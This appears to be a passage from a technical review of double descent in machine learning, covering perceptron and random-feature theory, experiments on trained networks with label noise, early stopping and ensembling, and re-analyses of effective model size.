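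Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, calculated the exact test error of large deep linear networks. They considered all the weights that fit the training set, using a Gaussian distribution to make small weights more probable, instead of following gradient descent. The average prediction is the same as a single-layer perceptron's, whatever the width or depth, and only the scatter of the predictions around this average depends on the architecture.

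As a result, widening the hidden layers steadily lowers the error if the Gaussian distribution strongly favours small weights, and steadily raises it if the distribution allows large ones. Li and Sompolinsky conclude that genuine double descent, with a peak as the network grows, does not occur in this system. The way the network learns does change where the width equals P, since a wider network can fit the data by adjusting its output weights alone, while a narrower one must also change its hidden weights. But the test error varies smoothly through this point.

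The error does peak when the number of examples, P, varies. For random inputs, it grows as 1/|1 − P/D| on both sides of P = D, as in the perceptron. When P > D, every set of weights that minimises the training error gives the same predictions as the perceptron, so width and depth do not affect them.

These results are a strong argument against locating the threshold by counting weights. The random-feature model peaks at N = P because its nonlinear units make the N output weights independent of one another. Nonlinearity doesn't always guarantee this independence. Misiakiewicz and Montanari note that a model whose output depends on only a few of its weights may be unable to fit its data even if it has more weights than examples. They also note that a model with fewer weights than examples can sometimes fit them exactly, although such solutions tend to be sensitive to noise and hard to compute.

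### Networks that learn their features

In random-feature models, the hidden weights never adapt to the task, so these models omit a central part of how neural networks learn. Two theories from 2025 include this adaptation and keep the number of examples proportional to the number of weights, which allows a more direct test of whether a load ratio of 1 is special.

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, studied a student network that has the same architecture as its teacher, with hidden layers whose width is proportional to the input dimension D. The number of weights in each network is therefore proportional to D², and the theory covers training sets whose size is also proportional to D². The student makes the Bayes prediction, so no method trained on the same data can have a lower average error.

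The main change they find, which they call specialisation, is that the student's hidden units begin to match individual units of the teacher once there is enough data. With little data, the student predicts about as well as a fixed-feature model with the best ridge penalty. After specialisation, its error falls below that of any fixed-feature model. In deeper networks each layer has its own transition, and the layers closest to the input specialise first. In a test with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, the optimal student outperformed a random-feature model with 33,750 trained weights, about three times as many as the student had.

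This student's error can't peak at a load ratio of 1, or anywhere else, because the average error of the Bayes prediction never rises with more data. Specialisation is therefore a transition in what the student learns about the teacher, unrelated to any divergence in the error. The theory doesn't rule out a peak in networks trained by gradient descent, which may perform much worse than the optimum. Barbier and colleagues found that training algorithms can settle on solutions without specialisation, depending on the teacher's output weights.

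Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, analysed gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. Their network has m hidden units and D inputs, and they hold P/(mD) fixed. This is the load ratio α, except that it leaves out the relatively few output weights. The labels are noisy and depend on a single direction in input space, through a nonlinear function that the network has to learn. The calculation replaces the random errors on the training examples with Gaussian ones, an approximation that closely matched the behaviour of real networks in their simulations.

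At α = 0.3, and with small starting output weights, training goes through three stages:

- In the first stage, whose length doesn't depend on m, the network discovers the important direction. The training and test errors fall together.
- In a long middle stage, the training error falls slowly and the test error stays roughly constant.
- After a time proportional to m, the network begins to fit the noise. The training error goes to zero, while the test error rises to that of a method with fixed features.

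Montanari and Urbani call the last stage unlearning, because the network loses the direction it had found. Early stopping would avoid this loss. Unlearning begins later in a wider network, so a larger model can be less likely to reach it within a given training time. This benefit of size is absent from the fully trained perceptron.

In this calculation, the network overfits well inside the overparameterised region, at a time that depends on its width. Counting equations and unknowns puts the perceptron's threshold at exactly 1, but whether a network that learns its features can fit all its labels depends on training as well as on α. Montanari and Urbani ask which combinations of load ratio and starting scale lead to zero training error, and they call the boundary an algorithmic interpolation threshold.

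## Experiments on trained neural networks

For a linear perceptron, the interpolation threshold can be found by counting equations and unknowns. No such formula exists for networks that learn their own features, so experimenters find the threshold by training larger and larger networks until the training error reaches zero. These experiments test predictions drawn from the perceptron about where the test error peaks, how label noise raises the peak, and whether weight decay, early stopping or averaging over many fits flattens it.

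### Ten equations per example

Belkin and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits. Each network had ten outputs, with a target of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine. With a squared loss, a perfect fit means matching ten numbers per image, or 40,000 in total. A network with H hidden units and 784 input pixels has 795H + 10 weights, so it has about 40,000 weights when H is about 50. The training error reached zero and the test error peaked near that size. The load ratio, counted as examples per weight, was only 0.1 there, but the network had one equation per weight, as in the perceptron.

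The same count explains their results for a random-features model. With 10,000 images, the peak was at 10,000 features. Each feature has a separate weight for each of the ten outputs, and each image gives one equation per output, so there are 100,000 weights for 100,000 equations. At the peak the model could not classify new digits, just as at α = 1 least squares with a sign teacher does no better than guessing. The weight vector was also longest there. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, the weight norm was about 695 with 40 random features and 159 with 4,000.

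The evidence from fully trained networks is less clear. Small networks tend to get stuck during training, so Belkin and colleagues started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of a smaller one, and each network above it from random weights. Rohin Shah objected in the Alignment Newsletter that this switch happens exactly where the peak appears. Shah read the test loss at the threshold as about 0.55 with reused weights but 0.35 with random starts throughout. Shah thought the small remaining bump could be noise, while Belkin and colleagues call it clearly discernible.

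Shah made a similar objection to the random-features result, because the minimum-norm rule selects a solution only beyond the threshold. That objection is weaker, since gradient descent from zero weights produces the whole curve. It gives the least-squares fit before the threshold and the minimum-norm fit beyond it.

*Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) repeated the experiment with two-layer networks and 4,000 MNIST digits. With the original labels, the test error curve changed shape only slightly at the threshold, but a distinct peak formed when 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. The peak in these networks therefore doesn't depend on reusing weights.

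### The jamming transition

Physicists also reached the threshold through an analogy with jamming. Particles that repel each other only at short range can avoid touching when they are sparse, but they jam above a critical density. In *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018) proposed that a network jams in the same way when it has too many training examples for its size. They used a form of the hinge loss, which can reach exactly zero.

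Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, estimated how large a network can be and still jam. Their argument counts the directions in weight space along which a stuck network could lower its loss:

- The curvature of the network's output would, on its own, let the loss fall along about half of the N directions.
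- Rectified linear units put kinks in the loss, which block somewhat less than a quarter of the N directions.
- Examples that the network has not yet fitted must block the rest, so there must be at least about N/4 of them.

Since there are only P examples, a stuck network can have at most about 4P weights. The threshold should therefore lie at a load ratio of at least 1/4. This bound is based on measured properties of the networks and some unproved assumptions, whereas the perceptron's threshold is exact.

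For random inputs with random labels, the number of weights at the threshold grew in proportion to P, as it does in a perceptron. The depth of the network, the number of inputs and the choice between hinge loss and cross-entropy (the usual multiclass form of the logistic loss) made little difference. But when Spigler and colleagues trained networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, the threshold size was much smaller and grew more slowly than P, possibly even leveling off.

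When the labels follow a rule, a load ratio measured at one training set size therefore can't be applied to another. In the extreme case, a perceptron trained with the logistic loss on labels from an error-free sign teacher has no threshold.

The training loss approaches zero smoothly at the jamming point, but the number of unfitted examples per weight jumps. Least squares behaves similarly in a perceptron with noisy labels. It fits every label when α is below 1 and misses every label when α is just above 1, but the average squared training error just above 1 is σ²(1 − 1/α), which goes smoothly to zero as α falls to 1.

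Spigler and colleagues then measured test error on MNIST with networks of five hidden layers, using up to 50,000 images. As the networks grew, the error fell, rose to a sharp cusp and then fell slowly. The cusps for different training set sizes lined up when they divided network size by the measured threshold size. This is good evidence for the location of the cusp, because the threshold came from the training loss alone. Beyond the cusp, the error kept falling up to the largest networks they measured, whereas the error of a plain perceptron eventually rises again as weights are added.

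### ResNets, convolutional networks and transformers

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) tested architectures closer to those in practical use. They varied the width of ResNet-18 and of a five-layer convolutional network, or CNN, which applies the same small filters across an image. They trained both on images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They also trained transformers to translate between languages.

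All the networks trained for a long time, the ResNets for 4,000 passes through the data, most of the CNNs for 500,000 steps and the transformers for 80,000 steps. To add label noise, the researchers gave a fixed fraction of the training images random wrong labels and kept those labels throughout training. The table shows where they reported double descent.

| Data | Network and optimiser | Added label noise | Peak as size grows | Peak as training continues |
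|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CNN, SGD | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN, SGD | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN, Adam | none | yes | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Adam | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Adam | 10% to 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100 | CNN, SGD | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, Adam | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, Adam | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
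| Translation | Transformer, Adam | none | yes | no |

SGD is gradient descent on small random batches of examples, and Adam is a variant that adapts the step size for each weight.

The peak moved to larger networks along with the interpolation threshold. More examples, more label noise and data augmentation (training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images) each had this effect, because they make a training set harder to fit and so a network has to be larger to reach zero training error. Label noise and augmentation change neither the number of weights nor the number of original images, so a simple load ratio could not have predicted the shifts they caused. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore proposed a measure of model complexity that depends on the data and the training procedure.

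The test error does not always peak exactly at the threshold. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise and found the threshold at a width of 18 (a standard ResNet-18 has a width of 64). With data augmentation, the test error peaked at a width below the threshold. The paper suggests that changing the width gives only coarse control over model size.

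### Label noise

In the perceptron, the error from label noise is proportional to the noise variance σ² at any given load ratio. Experiments on trained networks confirm the direction of this effect. Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and saw a plateau in test error around the threshold with the original labels, which grew into a peak as they added label noise. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports that the peak for five-layer CNNs rose and moved to larger network sizes at noise levels of 10% and 20%.

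The size of the effect is harder to compare. Wrong labels also move the threshold in a network, but not in least squares. Classification error can't exceed 100%, so it can't diverge as the perceptron's squared error does.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the peaks that occur without added noise to misspecification, meaning that the network can't represent the true rule exactly. They imagine replacing random label errors with errors from a fixed but complicated rule. A perfect predictor could then get every label right, but a network unable to represent the rule would behave as it does with random errors. The perceptron supports this reasoning, since the part of a sign teacher's output that a linear student can't fit acts as noise.

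Ordinary labelling mistakes could produce the same peaks. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* notes that CIFAR-100 is known to have far more wrong or ambiguous labels than CIFAR-10. The 2024 CNN experiments found a peak on CIFAR-10 with no added noise, and their paper also links that peak to errors in the original labels. For linear regression, Schaeffer and colleagues resolved this question by replacing every label with a linear model's prediction. A comparable test would relabel CIFAR-100 with the outputs of a trained network and train networks of the same architecture on those labels. If the peak disappeared in networks around the size of the labelling network, residual errors would be the likely cause.

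### Weight decay and early stopping

Early stopping removed the cusp in Spigler and colleagues' MNIST experiments. The lowest error reached during training fell steadily with network size, and it was much lower than the final error only near the threshold. Most of the peaks that Nakkiran and colleagues found also disappeared with the best stopping time, as the perceptron predicts. The exception was ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 without added noise, where a peak remained even with the best stopping time for every width.

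The results for weight decay agree less well with the perceptron. A CNN trained on noisy labels still had a peak with a weight decay of 0.0005, which is compatible with the perceptron, where too weak a penalty also leaves a slight rise. But Nakkiran and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 of fixed size with 20% label noise and varied the weight decay from 0 to 0.1. They found two descents, in a pattern that closely resembled the one for model size.

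A linear perceptron with equal-variance inputs can't produce that pattern. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, a penalty of strength c gives an average squared error of

(Sc² + σ²λ)/(N(λ + c)²).

For every λ, this falls until c reaches σ²/S and then rises, so the total error has a single minimum. The ResNet result is preliminary because strong weight decay made training unstable. Weight decay also acts differently in these networks because they rescale their layers' outputs during training, which cancels much of the direct effect of smaller weights.

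### Averaging many networks

Averaging is a more revealing test because the result depends on what differs between the networks. If five perceptrons train on the same inputs with independent label errors, averaging them divides the noise term by five, so the peak shrinks. If their labels are also the same, averaging has no effect at α = 1, because only one setting of the weights fits the data and every perceptron ends up with it.

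Nakkiran and colleagues combined the predictions of five ResNets by majority vote, training each network with a separate random draw of 15% label noise. Voting helped most near the threshold, which is consistent with the perceptron results. But because the five networks were trained on different wrong labels, we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from averaging over random starting weights. Voting also helped CNNs trained without label noise, where differences in wrong labels can't explain the improvement.

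Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained five-layer CNNs on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with 20% label noise. The networks had the same wrong labels and differed only in their starting weights and the order of the examples. Averages of 32 or 64 networks had no peak, so much of the peak in a single network must come from randomness in training. This randomness has no effect on a linear perceptron at its threshold.

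The random-features model matches the CNNs better than the perceptron does, because averaging over different sets of random features greatly lowers its peak at P = N. The CNNs peak where expected, but the perceptron's label-noise term accounts for only part of that peak.

When Cheng and Spiegel replaced every label with a random one, averaging 16 networks lowered the peak in test loss without removing it. They didn't average more than 16 in that case, so the remaining peak could come from the shared training labels, or it could disappear with more networks.

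### An approximate Bayesian average

A linear perceptron that makes the Bayes prediction has no peak. To approximate this prediction for CNNs, Cheng and Spiegel used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every step of gradient descent. The noise keeps the weights moving, and in the ideal case they spend time at each setting in proportion to its probability given the data and a Gaussian prior. For each width, Cheng and Spiegel ran eight chains, discarded the first 100,000 steps of each, and averaged the predicted probabilities from ten later points in every chain.

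They compared this average with ordinary SGD on completely random labels. The images contain no information about these labels, so the best prediction gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. The test loss of this prediction, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, is ln 10, or 2.303 nats.

At a width of 14, where the test loss peaked, the ordinary networks had an average loss of 8.659 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 5,800 for the correct label. The Bayesian average had a loss of 2.303 nats at that width and stayed close to that value at every other width. Classification error can't show this difference, because any prediction is wrong about 90% of the time when the labels are random.

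A CNN of width 14 has about 76,000 weights, so the peak was at a load ratio of roughly 0.66. Under the rule of one weight per example per class, it would have been at 500,000 weights. That rule assumes a squared loss, which requires ten exact outputs for each image. Under cross-entropy, the network only needs to give the right class the highest output to classify an image correctly. The perceptron's threshold for random labels is also higher for the logistic loss (α = 2) than for least squares (α = 1).

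A predictor that ignored the images would also score 2.303, so the random-label test shows only that the Bayesian average avoided confident mistakes. The test with 20% label noise is more informative because the networks have something to learn. In that test, the ordinary networks again had a peak in test loss, but the Bayesian average had no pronounced peak.

Cheng and Spiegel interpret these results with an upper bound on the excess test loss, which they split into four parts:

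- the effect of a true rule that the network can't represent;
- the loss that even the best predictor must accept in the worst case because it doesn't know the true weights;
- the cost of using a particular prior;
- the gap between a single best-fitting network and the Bayesian average.

The second part can't shrink as a family of models expands, so it can't cause a second descent. Random labels make the first part zero, because a network whose final weights are all zero already gives the right probabilities. The large gap between SGD and the Bayesian average in that experiment suggests that the fourth part is a major contributor to the peak. But Cheng and Spiegel did not estimate the other parts for their CNNs, and an upper bound doesn't show how much each part contributes to the actual loss. They also can't prove that the chains had converged, although running them for longer or with smaller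 steps changed the loss by no more than 0.019 nats.

### When more data hurts

The perceptron also predicts that extra examples can make a model worse if they bring it closer to the threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues found this in transformers translating from German to English. For some model sizes, the test loss was higher after training on 18,000 sentence pairs than on 4,000. The larger training set lowered the test loss at most sizes, but it also moved the peak to larger models. A transformer that could easily fit 4,000 pairs might therefore only just fit 18,000.

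A 4.5-fold increase in data can also increase the excess error of the perceptron in the worked example, with S = 1 and σ² = 0.2. With 1,000 weights, the excess error rises from 0.82 for 250 examples to 1.6 for 1,125.

The effect was weaker in CNNs on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. Training on four times as many images did not help networks in a range of sizes near the threshold, but it did help smaller and larger ones. Nakkiran and colleagues never saw extra data hurt when they stopped training at the best time.

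### Peaks during training

Nakkiran and colleagues also tracked the test error of individual networks during training. On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, the error of the smallest ResNets fell throughout. In medium-sized ones it fell and then rose, and in large ones it fell, rose and fell again. This last pattern appeared with three optimisers and three learning-rate schedules. With 10% noise, the final error could be lower than the first minimum, in which case stopping when the error first rose would have given a worse network.

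In their table, no setting without added noise had such a peak. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* looked for the minimum amount of noise needed to produce one in ResNet-18, averaging over ten random seeds. At widths of 64 (the standard) and 92, a strong peak appeared only when more than 2.5% of the labels were wrong. At a width of 32, there was little or no peak at any noise level tested, up to 10%.

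Shah doubted that the explanation for linear models could cover peaks during training. The network would first have to memorise the noise in a harmful way and then switch to a harmless way, which Shah thought implausible. In the model of Pezeshki and colleagues, a linear student with fast and slow features can recover from overfitting, which partly answers the objection. But the student recovers by learning the part of the rule that had looked like noise, and truly random labels have no such part.

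In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) tracked separately how networks learned correctly and wrongly labelled images. They trained three fully connected networks for 100,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. The largest, with six hidden layers, learned only the correctly labelled images in its first 100 epochs. Its test loss then rose while it learned the wrong labels, and began to fall again after about 7,000 epochs, by which time it already fitted both groups well.

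Neither of the two smaller networks had a second descent, though both trained for a million epochs and fitted the wrong labels about equally well. Weight counts don't explain the difference. The networks have about 14.4, 9.2 and 3.7 million weights, so even the smallest has more than seven weights for every combination of image and class. Kubo and colleagues call the pattern consistent with the earlier ResNet results, but Nakkiran and colleagues saw the rise in test loss at medium size, while here the smallest network had it and the middle one didn't.

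Kubo and colleagues propose that the largest network processes correctly and wrongly labelled images along separate internal paths. In its later layers, the average activity for wrongly labelled frogs, for example, grew less similar to that for correctly labelled ones. One unit in the second hidden layer also became far more active than the others at about the time the test loss began to fall. But the middle-sized network separated the two groups just as well, and both smaller networks eventually developed very active units too. Neither feature is therefore enough to cause a second descent, and Kubo and colleagues did not remove either one to see whether the descent disappeared.

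Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) asked in *Two Speeds of Learning* whether the problem lies in a network's learned features or in its final layer, which is a set of linear units. They added label noise to produce a peak during training. At intervals they froze the features and fitted a new final layer with a penalty on its weights. With noisy labels, the new layer classified both training and test images more accurately than the network's own final layer. This fits the perceptron account, in which a penalty protects a linear unit from noisy labels.

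The features also changed, which can't happen to a perceptron's inputs. As test accuracy fell, the classes became harder to separate in the features, and the accuracy of the newly fitted layer stopped improving. When Chou and colleagues removed the label noise, the peak and these changes disappeared. They conclude that the peak comes from a non-standard training recipe.

### How far the experiments are from normal training

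OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the 2019 experiments, says that the peak appears when training uses neither early stopping nor regularisation. Most practical training uses at least one of them. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* gives this as a possible reason why studies of how vision transformers improve with size generally don't show double descent. Belkin and colleagues had already suggested that early stopping and the peak's narrowness had helped to hide it from earlier researchers.

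Datasets of 4,000 digits or 50,000 small photographs are small enough that researchers can train many networks on either side of the threshold. For ImageNet, which has about a million images and a thousand classes, Belkin and colleagues' count puts the threshold at roughly a billion weights, more than many ImageNet networks had in 2019. By that count, those networks would be in the classical regime, where the ordinary U-shaped curve applies. But the same count was more than six times too high for Cheng and Spiegel's CNNs, so it isn't a reliable way to tell which side of the threshold a large classifier is on.

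## Re-analyses of what counts as model size

A perceptron's error peaks at one example per weight because each weight gives it one more independent way to change its outputs. When some weights are redundant, the model can fit less than its number of weights would imply, and the peak moves away from one example per weight.

### Redundant weights

Suppose every input to a perceptron comes with two exact copies. Three weights then multiply the same number, and only their sum affects the output. The minimum-norm solution splits that sum equally, so the student predicts exactly as it would without the copies but has three times as many weights. With 300 examples, its error peaks at 900 weights, a raw load ratio of one third. At 300 weights, where the raw load ratio is 1, the student has only 100 distinct inputs, and its excess error is only 0.1 with the worked example's values (S = 1 and σ² =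 0.2).

Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, simulated a more general case, in which the redundant features are linear combinations of the useful ones. If each useful feature comes with β redundant ones, the peak lies at β + 1 weights per example, so changing β can move the peak to almost any load ratio.

They suggest measuring model size by the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, instead of the number of weights. The rank is the number of independent directions in weight space along which the loss curves. It is limited by the number of weights in a small model and by the data in a large one, and the peak lies where the two limits are equal. For a squared loss with K outputs, the data limit the rank to K times the number of examples, which explains why the digit classifiers of Belkin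 and colleagues, with ten outputs, peaked at about ten weights per example.

### The smallest non-zero curvature

Singh and colleagues connect the Hessian to test loss by considering the effect of adding a test example to the training set. The current loss on that example equals the loss after retraining with it plus the improvement from retraining, which they estimate without retraining. Along each direction, the new example shifts the weights by an amount inversely proportional to the curvature, so one example can move them a long way in a nearly flat direction. A large improvement means the network's original prediction was poor.

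This leads to a lower bound on the test loss that is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian. In a linear perceptron, the Hessian is the input correlation matrix up to a constant factor, so the bound describes the familiar mechanism but also covers nonlinear networks. If the lower bound diverges, the test loss must diverge too, which the upper bound of Kuzborskij and colleagues could not show.

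The proof assumes that the sensitivities of the output to the weights initially behave like independent random vectors, and that training changes their smallest eigenvalue by no more than a constant factor. In one set of networks, the factor ranged from 0.34 to 12. The proof also places the divergence at a fixed ratio of weights to examples, but does not show that this ratio is 1.

Finding every eigenvalue takes a lot of computation, so the experiments used very small networks. With 40 shrunken images and ten outputs, the threshold was near 400 weights. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue dropped towards zero where the test loss peaked. Near the threshold, this eigenvalue made up 86% of the sum of inverse eigenvalues for CIFAR-10 and 98% for MNIST.

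The rank count does not correctly predict the peak for models trained with cross-entropy. For ten classes, it suggests a peak at nine weights per example, but Singh and colleagues found it near one. At that peak, the entire Hessian shrank towards zero, because the loss becomes flat once the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1. The CNNs of Cheng and Spiegel, also trained with cross-entropy, peaked at about 1.5 weights per example.

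### Two kinds of complexity on one axis

Belkin and colleagues also reported double descent in methods other than neural networks. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, repeated three of those experiments, on decision trees, boosting and regression with random features, using 10,000 MNIST digits. They argue that in all three, parameters are added first in one way and then in another along the model-size axis, and that the second descent begins at the switch.

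The switch is easiest to see with trees. A decision tree sorts examples into leaves and predicts the average label in each leaf. Belkin and colleagues first gave a single tree more leaves, until it could grow no further. They then added parameters by averaging more and more fully grown trees. When Curth and colleagues varied only the number of leaves, the error followed a U or levelled off, and adding trees never raised the error. They could move or remove the peak by starting to add trees at a smaller number of leaves.

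Boosting trains small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. This experiment increased the parameter count first by adding boosting rounds and then, once the training error was close to zero, by averaging independent boosted models. The results were similar.

In regression, adding random features has different effects below and above the threshold, though it seems to be the only way to enlarge the model. Curth and colleagues prove that with P examples and more than P features, the minimum-norm solution is the same as ordinary least squares on P combinations of those features. These combinations are the principal components, the directions in which the training inputs vary. Up to the threshold, each new feature adds a fitted component. Beyond it, the number of fitted components stays at P, and further features only improve the components. The error followed a U-shaped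 curve when they varied only the number of components, and fell steadily when they added only surplus features.

Curth and colleagues could also move this peak, create several peaks, or produce a second descent in models that never fit their training data exactly, but only by leaving out some principal components. Leaving out the weakest ones removes the smallest singular values, which is how Schaeffer and colleagues flattened the peak in ordinary regression. For unpenalised least squares that uses every feature, the switch still comes at the threshold, so these experiments do not contradict the perceptron formulas.

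### Effective parameters

Curth and colleagues then replace the raw count with a measure of how many parameters a model effectively uses. All three methods predict a weighted sum of the training labels. If sᵢ is the weight on label i for a given input, the effective number of parameters is

P × (average over inputs of the sum of sᵢ²).

A method that averages the labels of the k nearest examples gives each label a weight of 1/k, so it has P/k effective parameters. Ordinary regression with fewer weights than examples has as many effective parameters as weights when we average over the training inputs. A model that interpolates reproduces each training label from that label alone, so it always has P effective parameters on the training inputs.

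On new inputs the count can keep changing. Independent label errors of variance σ² add σ² times the sum of sᵢ² to a prediction's error, so the count follows directly from the perceptron's noise terms. The table shows the results for 1,000 examples at the worked example's noise level.

| Weights | Effective parameters, training inputs | Effective parameters, new inputs | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
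| 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 800 | 800 | 4,000 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | infinite | infinite |
| 1,250 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 111 | 0.92 |

When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the number of effective parameters measured on new inputs, the second descent disappeared in all three experiments. Beyond the threshold, larger models had fewer effective parameters, so their points moved back along the horizontal axis and formed part of an ordinary U-shaped curve.

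The perceptron's error curve folds in a similar way when plotted against q, the number of effective parameters per example on new inputs. The excess error of an overparameterised student is S/(1 + q) + σ²q, which is U-shaped with a minimum of 0.69 at q ≈ 1.24. Students with fewer weights than examples have no bias, so their excess error lies on a separate line, σ²q.

The second term of that formula shows that the effective count is the noise part of the error in different units. Plotting error against this count therefore does not explain why noise does most harm at α = 1, which still has to be explained by the small eigenvalues.

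The distinction between training inputs and new inputs helps explain why statisticians overlooked the second descent. They traditionally measured error on fresh labels for the training inputs. A model that interpolates reproduces its noisy training labels at those inputs, so its error stays at 2σ² however large the model becomes.

Curth and colleagues deliberately leave out deep networks. Nakkiran and colleagues varied width under a fixed training procedure, with no visible switch like the one from adding leaves to adding trees. The regression example shows that a switch can be hidden, but nobody has yet separated the width of a deep network into two such axes.

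### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran and colleagues measure model size by effective model complexity, the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches an average training error of at most ε (they use ε = 0.1). Longer training raises this number even if the network stays the same. They conjecture that raising it lowers the test error when it is well below or well above the actual number of training examples, but may increase the test error when the two numbers are close.

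The threshold is defined using only training error, while the peak is in test error, so the definition does not guarantee that the peak falls at the threshold. When the threshold moved in the experiments, the peak moved too.

In the perceptron, too, the effective model complexity can differ from the number of examples at which test error peaks. A student with 1,000 weights and label noise of variance 0.2 has an effective model complexity of 2,000 examples if we set the tolerance on squared training error to 0.1, but its test error peaks at 1,000 examples. The two numbers agree only as the tolerance goes to zero.

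The objection is stronger against the conjecture's vague wording. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that they chose ε heuristically and do not formally define "sufficiently smaller" or "sufficiently larger". A peak somewhat away from the threshold can therefore always count as close to it. Kubo and colleagues' two smaller networks fitted their wrong labels and never had a second descent, but a defender could reply that the networks' complexity was not yet large enough.

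### Wilson's case against a new theory

Wilson argues that double descent looks mysterious only if complexity is equated with the number of parameters. In one experiment, he fitted a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty that grew with the degree of each term. It predicted at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, for every target and amount of data he tried. The penalised polynomial is flexible, but it uses the higher terms only when they are needed to fit the data.

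He bases the general case on bounds that are decades old. For an error between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/π) + ln(1/δ))/(2P)).

Here π is the trained model's prior probability, set before seeing the data. If shorter descriptions have higher prior probability, a model that compresses to C bits has ln(1/π) of at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. With 50,000 examples, no training errors and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits has a test error of at most 8.4%, and one that needs 10,000 bits has at most 26%. The bound does not include the number of weights. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6%.

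An upper bound doesn't show where the error peaks. To explain the shape of the curve, Wilson uses the effective dimensionality of the Hessian, the sum of λ/(λ + c) over its eigenvalues λ, where c is a penalty. This sum roughly counts the directions that the data determine. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and in a linear model, the effective dimensionality rose until the threshold and then fell along with the test loss. Wilson's explanation is that flat solutions, which are easier to compress, fill a growing share of weight space as a model grows.

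Curth and colleagues object that this measure does not fall beyond the threshold in linear regression. This holds when the training examples and c are fixed, because adding an input cannot lower the non-zero eigenvalues and so cannot lower the sum. The measure can therefore fall in a linear model only if something else changes with the model's size, such as the scale of the inputs. The cross-entropy results of Singh and colleagues also fit poorly with an explanation based on flatness, because the test loss was worst exactly where the Hessian almost vanished.

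Wilson's historical point that double descent is older than deep learning is stronger. He does not claim that deep learning is fully understood, and he lists feature learning among the things that do set neural networks apart.

### Generalized aliasing

If a sensor takes eight readings a second, a wave of nine cycles per second gives the same readings as a wave of one. Engineers call this aliasing. Transtrum, Hart and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized aliasing explains double descent and informs model design*, extend the idea to any model that is linear in its parameters, and divide its error into three parts:

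- Model insufficiency is the part of the target that the model leaves out.
- Data insufficiency is the part that the model includes but the data do not determine.
- Generalized aliasing is the error that arises when the fit attributes left-out structure or noise to the model's own parameters.

These correspond, in order, to the three terms in the error of an overparameterised perceptron with missing inputs. Only the aliasing term diverges at α = 1.

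In the 2024 preprint *eGAD! double descent is explained by Generalized Aliasing Decomposition*, Transtrum and colleagues prove that adding a feature can raise an upper bound on aliasing only if the feature is linearly independent of the earlier ones. Redundant features can't raise the bound, which agrees with the simulation by Singh and colleagues.

Having one parameter per example does not by itself cause a peak in error. The discrete Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, fits as many coefficients as there are samples, yet engineers routinely use it on noisy signals. When the samples are evenly spaced, the waves are perpendicular and all the singular values are equal, so none is close to zero and label noise adds only σ² to the error. In a model of the energy of metal alloys, Transtrum and colleagues found several peaks where examples outnumbered parameters, but none where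 the two numbers were equal.

Much of this analysis requires only the inputs, so a researcher can look for likely peaks before collecting any labels. Klishin and colleagues say it predicts where peaks occur, but not the exact shape of the curve. For sea temperature reconstruction, their own formula gives the whole curve from the data's singular values and the sensor positions. The calculation takes 3 seconds on a laptop, compared with about 50 minutes for direct simulation.

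### Choosing a model size in practice

None of these measures changes the error of any trained model. Someone building a network chooses its width, not its effective number of parameters, and Nakkiran and colleagues stress that they found realistic settings in which bigger models did worse. Someone who stops widening a network when the error rises could miss an even wider one that does better.

The peak is also a practical problem in engineering. Klishin and colleagues report that reconstruction methods commonly use as many sensors as patterns, which is "the worst possible operating point" without a penalty. The documentation of a popular software package shows the peak, but researchers in the field had not discussed it as a separate phenomenon. Klishin and colleagues recommend using a penalty and fewer sensors, which gave a lower error with less computation.

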